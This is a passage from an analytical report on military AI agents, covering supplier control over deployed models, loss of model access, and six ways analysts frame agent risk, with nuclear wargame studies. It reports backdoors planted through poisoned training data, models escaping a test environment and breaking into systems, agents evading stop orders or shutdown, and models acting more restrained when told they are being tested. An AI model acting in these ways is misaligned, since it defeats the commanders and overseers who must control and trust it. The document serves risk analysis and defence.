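### What a supplier can still control

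The cases also clarified how much power a supplier has over a model after delivering it. The department first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude down or alter it during an operation. Lin's order treats it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot do this. A deployed model does not change by itself, and the company cannot access it or see what users ask it. The department later said that such access was not its real concern.

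The department argued that Anthropic could train a future version of Claude to behave in ways the department had not agreed to. A supplier cannot patch a model like ordinary software, so it trains a new one to replace the old. The D.C. Circuit accepted the department's concern, reasoning that the department cannot keep using old models forever.

The department and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it, and Lin noted that the department's record did not explain why those tests would miss such a change. One plausible reason is that tests can miss rare behaviour and hidden backdoors. But that is true of every supplier's models, so changing supplier would not remove the danger. The department conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect, so its case against Anthropic depended on whether the company could be trusted.

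Suppliers can also train a model to refuse some requests. Stanciuc reports that, according to the D.C. Circuit, such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One known case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one built for national security users. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

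For a commander, an unexpected refusal is a failure, whatever the reason for it. If an agent completes 40 steps of an evacuation plan and declines the next because a phrase resembles a prohibited request, the staff must finish the work by hand, perhaps with little time left. Testers should look for refusals as they would for any other error, and suppliers can help by stating in advance which requests their models will decline.

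### Other suppliers' terms

The department has approved Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT for GenAI.mil. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised the same concerns. This is one side's account of the negotiations, and the wording of a contract matters more than whether a company objected.

OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the department broke with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it included a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. He added that the department already reflected both terms in law and policy. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater". Amodei was a competitor in a dispute at the time, so his view is not independent evidence of how well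 the safeguards work.

Both companies named nearly the same dangers, but a limit's strength depends on who can change it. If a contract bans only what law and department policy already forbid, the department can relax the ban by changing its policy. Anthropic's limits would have stayed in place until the company agreed to change them. Such limits give the public an extra safeguard if the department's rules are too weak, but they also let an unelected private company decide what an armed force may do with a tool the force depends on.

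### Losing access to a model

The dispute also showed how quickly users can lose a model. Lin's order records that the government's personnel office blocked Claude "effective immediately" on 27 February, and that the agency responsible for nuclear weapons told teams to pause work that used it. The Department of War had called Claude a risk but gave itself more time. Trade associations told the court that some of their members might have to re-engineer products they sold the government.

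A government can also interrupt supply by restricting a model's export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July after 19 days. It is unclear whether defence users lost access. The Department of War had been removing Claude, but Lin's order cites news reports from the spring that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time. An agency that connected to Anthropic's commercial service would have lost access, but one that ran its own copy on a closed network could have kept using it, because Anthropic cannot switch off a model deployed there.

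Replacing a model means reworking and retesting the agents that use it, because the headquarters built their instructions, tools and stored memories around the old model, and its test results show only how that model behaved. Suppose it runs 20 agents and requires 300 error-free trials of each to show that failures are rarer than about one in 100. A new model would require at least 6,000 new trials. At ten minutes each, with ten running at once, they would take about four days without a break, not counting time to fix problems. A headquarters that lost its model during a battle would have to use an untested replacement or do the work by hand.

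A department could prepare for losing access to a model by testing its agents on a second supplier's model and repeating those tests whenever either model changed. This roughly doubles the cost of testing, and the backup may share some of the first model's weaknesses. Contracts can also require notice before a supplier retires a version, but this doesn't protect against an order from the government. Keeping a copy of an approved model on the department's own computers protects against both, as long as the government lets its forces use it. The copy would slowly fall behind newer models, including those an opponent might use, so staff would also have to keep practising the work without it.

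## How security analysts frame the risk

Analysts agree that defence agents can fail, but they disagree about which failure matters most. Some worry about hackers, others about untested software or an accidental war, and some fear losing to an opponent who adopted agents sooner. Their advice differs as a result, so a headquarters that follows only one group of analysts may reduce one danger and increase another.

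Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a standoff over an island. One side has an agent that monitors satellite images, radio intercepts and ship movements, and proposes targets. At 03:00 it reports that the opponent's mobile missile launchers have left their base, and proposes a strike on four launchers and their command post. A state may move its launchers out of base to prepare an attack or to protect them from one. The table shows what could go wrong according to each of six common views of the risk.

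| View of the agent | Failure in the crisis | Who is mainly responsible | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack surface | The opponent plants false reports, and the agent proposes the wrong targets | The attacker, and officials who gave the agent needless power | Limit the harm a hijacked agent can do |
| An insider with access | The agent sends the target list outside the headquarters | The developer that trained it and the headquarters that trusted it | Vet the agent, restrict its access and monitor it |
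| An unproven military system | The agent mistakes decoys for launchers | Officials who fielded it without enough evidence | Test it before extending its role |
| Something that may escape control | The agent keeps directing drones after an officer tells it to stop | The developer, and anyone who removed safeguards | Enforce limits and shutdown from outside the model |
| A source of escalation | The launchers are real, but the opponent takes the strike for the start of a nuclear attack | Leaders who let the agent set the pace | Protect time for judgment and test the agent's advice |
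| An advantage lost through slow adoption | The headquarters has no agent, and its staff find the launchers after they fire | Officials who delayed | Field agents sooner and reorganise staffs around them |

In the escalation case the agent identifies the launchers correctly, so neither better security nor more accurate software would have prevented the failure.

### Hijacked agents and disloyal insiders

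Siskind and colleagues argue that designers should treat agents as an attack surface. Because an ordinary document can contain a malicious instruction, they want designers to assume that some attacks will succeed. They recommend a method from Idaho National Laboratory in which engineers list unacceptable outcomes, trace how each could happen, and redesign the system to prevent them. For example, to prevent a strike that no commander approved, a headquarters could keep its targeting agent on a network with no connection to weapons.

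They also want American agencies to buy agents on a principle of "least agency", which limits an agent's freedom to act as well as its access to data. Siskind and colleagues expect hostile states to attack such systems, and cite a Chinese doctrine of disabling an opponent's decision-making before a war begins. The doctrine is a reason to expect attempts, but it doesn't indicate how many would succeed.

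The method works best for dangers that someone can define in advance, so Siskind and colleagues would add monitoring and human oversight. A list of unacceptable actions could easily omit an accurate, authorised strike that the opponent misinterprets.

The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Trump administration's AI agenda, compares agents to people inside an organisation. It argues that the armed forces would not admit a recruit they could not trust to follow orders, and should hold agents to the same standard. Just as a foreign power can recruit an insider, it could corrupt a model by poisoning its training data, which might lead a targeting agent to ignore one type of launcher.

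The institute cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 13 billion parameters. It also describes a lone researcher who planted text in public code repositories, which DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. The researcher later used the resulting backdoor to get around the model's safeguards.

These cases are good evidence that poisoning is possible. The institute has weaker evidence for its warning about Chinese staff at American AI companies. It cites the share of leading researchers who took their first degrees in China, a Chinese law that requires citizens to help the intelligence services, and the conviction of a Google researcher for taking technology to China. None of this shows that an employee has poisoned a model.

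Several of the institute's proposed defences, such as tamper-resistant logs and staged opportunities to misbehave, resemble those used against disloyal staff. The institute also proposes using small, trusted models to flag suspicious actions for review. But an employer can check a recruit's past and threaten punishment, which it cannot do in the same way with a model. If a model has a backdoor, so does every copy of it, whereas disloyalty can be confined to one officer.

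### The control deficit

In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at West Point's Army Cyber Institute treat cyber agents as systems that armed forces do not yet know how to use responsibly. They describe a "control deficit", the gap between what agents can do and people's ability to control them. It has four parts: technical weaknesses, lack of trust, inadequate rules, and the risk of escalation as attackers adopt the same tools.

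They argue that each part makes the others worse. Operators distrust agents whose failures they cannot predict, so organisations delay using them. Officials then lack the experience to write good rules. Meanwhile, opponents adopt agents, which leaves less time to fix the technical weaknesses. The crisis headquarters might leave its targeting agent out of exercises because nobody trusts it, and so never learn that it confuses decoys with launchers. When the opponent starts using agents, the commander might switch it on anyway.

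Dotterrer and colleagues developed this account over three months of weekly expert discussions and describe it as interpretive. It shows how the problems could be connected but does not measure how strongly. The cycle may also be easier to break than they suggest. The Army's Task Force Lexington is gaining experience by giving agents narrow jobs under close supervision, which requires much less trust than full deployment.

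Some of their technical evidence is now out of date. They note that GPT-5.2 Codex scored zero on a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations, and conclude that agents can't carry out fully autonomous attacks on sophisticated opponents until they become more consistent. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had left a test environment and broken into another company's systems without being asked to. This weakens their claim about what agents can do but supports their warning that agents' abilities are growing faster than the means to control them.

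Fluent output is poor evidence that a system is ready. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, a training centre in Norway, reports in *From Strategy to Code* that it had a language model play a complete wargame alone. The model produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When it assisted human players, it was good at teaching but less accurate at carrying out the game's procedures. A targeting agent could similarly give a convincing account of launchers' movements after skipping a step that would have shown the launchers were decoys.

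### Loss of control

Rickli and Knappe call an agent "rogue" when it behaves in unintended or harmful ways outside human control. Most of the causes they list are mundane, such as incomplete data, outdated permissions and poor monitoring. At the extreme, they consider agents that coordinate many copies of themselves and evade shutdown. They also mention agents in nuclear command systems, but call that possibility speculative.

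In the standoff, an officer might tell the targeting agent to stop flying drones near the island because they are provoking the opponent. The agent could treat the order as an obstacle and get the same images by directing an ally's drones. Models worked around restrictions in 2026, but in companies' tests and internal use rather than in a military headquarters. Predicting a catastrophic loss of control from those incidents requires a judgment about where the technology is heading. Analysts who focus on disobedience can also overlook the danger of an obedient agent helping a commander carry out a disastrous order.

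### Escalation between states

Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. Rickli and Knappe argue that agents could weaken it by shortening the time for decisions and misreading ambiguous signals. Governments might also use force more readily if some of the losses in combat were machines rather than people.

An agent that works well could also be destabilising. An opponent who knows that the agent can find launchers within minutes has a reason to move them earlier or fire them sooner. But better information could also show that a feared attack is only an exercise. Rickli and Knappe accept that agents might favour either attack or defence.

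Much of the direct evidence comes from simulations. The best-known early experiment, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe its design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Eight agents, all built on the same model, each ran a fictional nation for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and the pattern was hard to predict. But peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

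Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Its average escalation score fell by 48% when they reduced the randomness of its output almost to zero, and by 57% when they asked it to consider ways to de-escalate before acting. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Simple changes can reduce escalation, but they tested only one model and did not measure whether the nations that escalated less achieved their goals.

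### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

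At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing. Three games ended in full-scale nuclear war, but a model chose that outcome in only one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum.

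GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the scenarios also differed, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Even so, a model that seems restrained in a test without time pressure may not stay restrained in a crisis.

The rules of the game probably contributed to the high rates. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne's instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Under these conditions, escalation was often a sensible way to win. But the rules don't fully explain the rates, because the three models behaved very differently under them.

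### Models asked for recommendations

Agents in a headquarters are more likely to advise than to lead. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that role by asking eight models to recommend a course of action. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied details such as which country the model was advising, put every version to each model five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

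Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers agreeing for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The benchmark's rate of nuclear use looks far lower than Payne's, partly because Payne counted games and the benchmark counts single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). The different rules and roles probably explain much of the remaining gap.

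Models can also appear safer when they are told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with an added statement that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. With that statement, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, and every model became less willing.

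Chupilkin found that such a sentence worked mainly by making models give less weight to the chance of success and to public support. It did not reliably make them give more weight to civilian deaths. If a headquarters left the sentence in an agent's standing instructions, the agent's advice could therefore be calmer but no better.

### What simulations show about advisers

These experiments can show testers which tendencies to look for in a military agent. Based on Payne's results, they could check whether the targeting agent proposes harsher options when an officer writes "decide by 04:00". Based on the benchmark, they could ask the same question several times. Neither experiment gives the probability that an agent would lead a state into war, because no human commander was there to accept, reject or ignore the advice. The models also answered prepared prompts, while the targeting agent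 would search live feeds and choose what to report.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide data about models, not about how people behave in crises. They suggest that models escalate partly because they learn from writing about nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve in much more depth than accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. They call this explanation plausible but do not claim to have proved it.

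Experiments on AI advice need human decision-makers. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach argues that wargames should also examine where AI influence on human choices could be dangerous. Researchers could run the island crisis with some staffs using the targeting agent and others working without it, then compare how often each group attacked, waited or contacted the opponent. They could also measure the share of proposed targets that are civilian, or that serve both civilian and military purposes, as Drinkall (2025) does in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*.

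The procedures around the agent would also matter. Kahn and colleagues warn that commanders could cause harm by ordering staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training individual officers to be sceptical would not solve that problem.

### The argument from competition

In July 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published one of the fullest arguments for adopting AI agents faster. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that American military staffs still follow a Napoleonic model that is too slow for modern war. Headquarters have grown to handle more information, but larger staffs are harder to coordinate, and China plans to attack the networks they depend on. Agents could combine intelligence and recommend actions, letting smaller staffs do the same work.

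They compare three designs for such staffs and prefer the one that adapts most easily. They would keep people on the staff, because officers would still have to check the agents' recommendations and take over if the networks failed. In the island crisis, a small staff with an agent might notice the launchers an hour earlier. The commander could use that hour to contact the opponent as well as prepare a strike, so faster analysis could leave more time for judgment.

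The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes military use of agents, funded the study. Strohmeyer directs agentic warfare at Scale AI, which sells them. These interests are a reason to want independent evidence, though they do not make the argument wrong. Jensen also led the nuclear benchmark, which has four co-authors from Scale AI and does not support using language models for nuclear decisions. Its findings are more credible because they do not serve the company's commercial interest.

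Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* predicts that the first nation to make full use of agents in military decisions will shape the century. An article in Small Wars Journal goes further and describes a hypothetical war between much more capable systems, in which the side that slows down for human intervention is destroyed. It would still leave the decision to start a war to people.

The argument depends on three claims: that opponents will field agents, that those agents will work, and that speed will decide the outcome. The best evidence concerns speed. In the Air Force wargame, for example, new tools made staff decisions seven times faster. But the value of speed depends on the situation. Saving 50 minutes could be decisive if the launchers will fire in half an hour, but makes little difference if they are moving to safety and will stay there for days.

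Rickli and Knappe add that going first can be a disadvantage if the early systems are insecure, because "fast followers" can learn from the pioneer's mistakes. Supporters of early adoption can reply that latecomers would lack the years of practice staff need, but a headquarters can gain that practice in exercises without giving an agent authority in a real crisis. Racing is also dangerous because if each side cuts human review for fear that the other will, both become less safe and neither gains an advantage.

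### Where the recommendations agree and conflict

Analysts from most of these schools would restrict the targeting agent's permissions, record its actions and practise with it before a crisis. Many who favour rapid adoption also want security. The America First Policy Institute argues that better standards would speed adoption by giving agencies the confidence to use agents. In The Conversation's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), Jensen calls for staffs that use agents to be stress-tested under cyber and electronic attack, and for officers to learn how agents work.

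Analysts disagree most about when the agent should have to wait for a person. Those worried about escalation want time for someone to consider why the launchers moved, while supporters of rapid adoption fear that the delay will lose the battle. The America First Policy Institute also doubts that constant approval works, because it slows agents down and encourages automation bias. The headquarters could let the agent search and analyse without waiting, but require a pause before any strike that the opponent might mistake for a nuclear attack. The commander could shorten that pause only if independent evidence showed that a launch was imminent.

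Security also conflicts with access to information, because cutting the agent's feeds might remove the intercept that shows the launchers are only dispersing for safety. A shutdown switch protects against an agent that ignores orders, but an opponent could try to trigger it, and staff who have come to depend on the agent would then lose their picture of the situation in the middle of the crisis.

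None of these works gives a well-founded probability for the outcome it warns of. The evidence is strongest for the early steps towards each failure and weakest for the consequences in war.

| View of the agent | What researchers have measured or observed | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | How often attacks succeed against commercial agents | How often a hostile state could deceive a protected military agent |
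| Insider | Poisoning in experiments and in one released model | Whether anyone has poisoned, or will poison, a model that armed forces use |
| Unproven system | Errors and inconsistency, mostly on civilian tasks | How often the agent would misidentify targets in a crisis |
| Escape from control | Models working around restrictions in tests and company use | Whether such behaviour could become catastrophic |
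| Escalation | Models' choices in simulated crises | Whether their advice would make human leaders more likely to go to war |
| Slow adoption | Time saved in exercises and staff work | Whether a slower side would lose a war |
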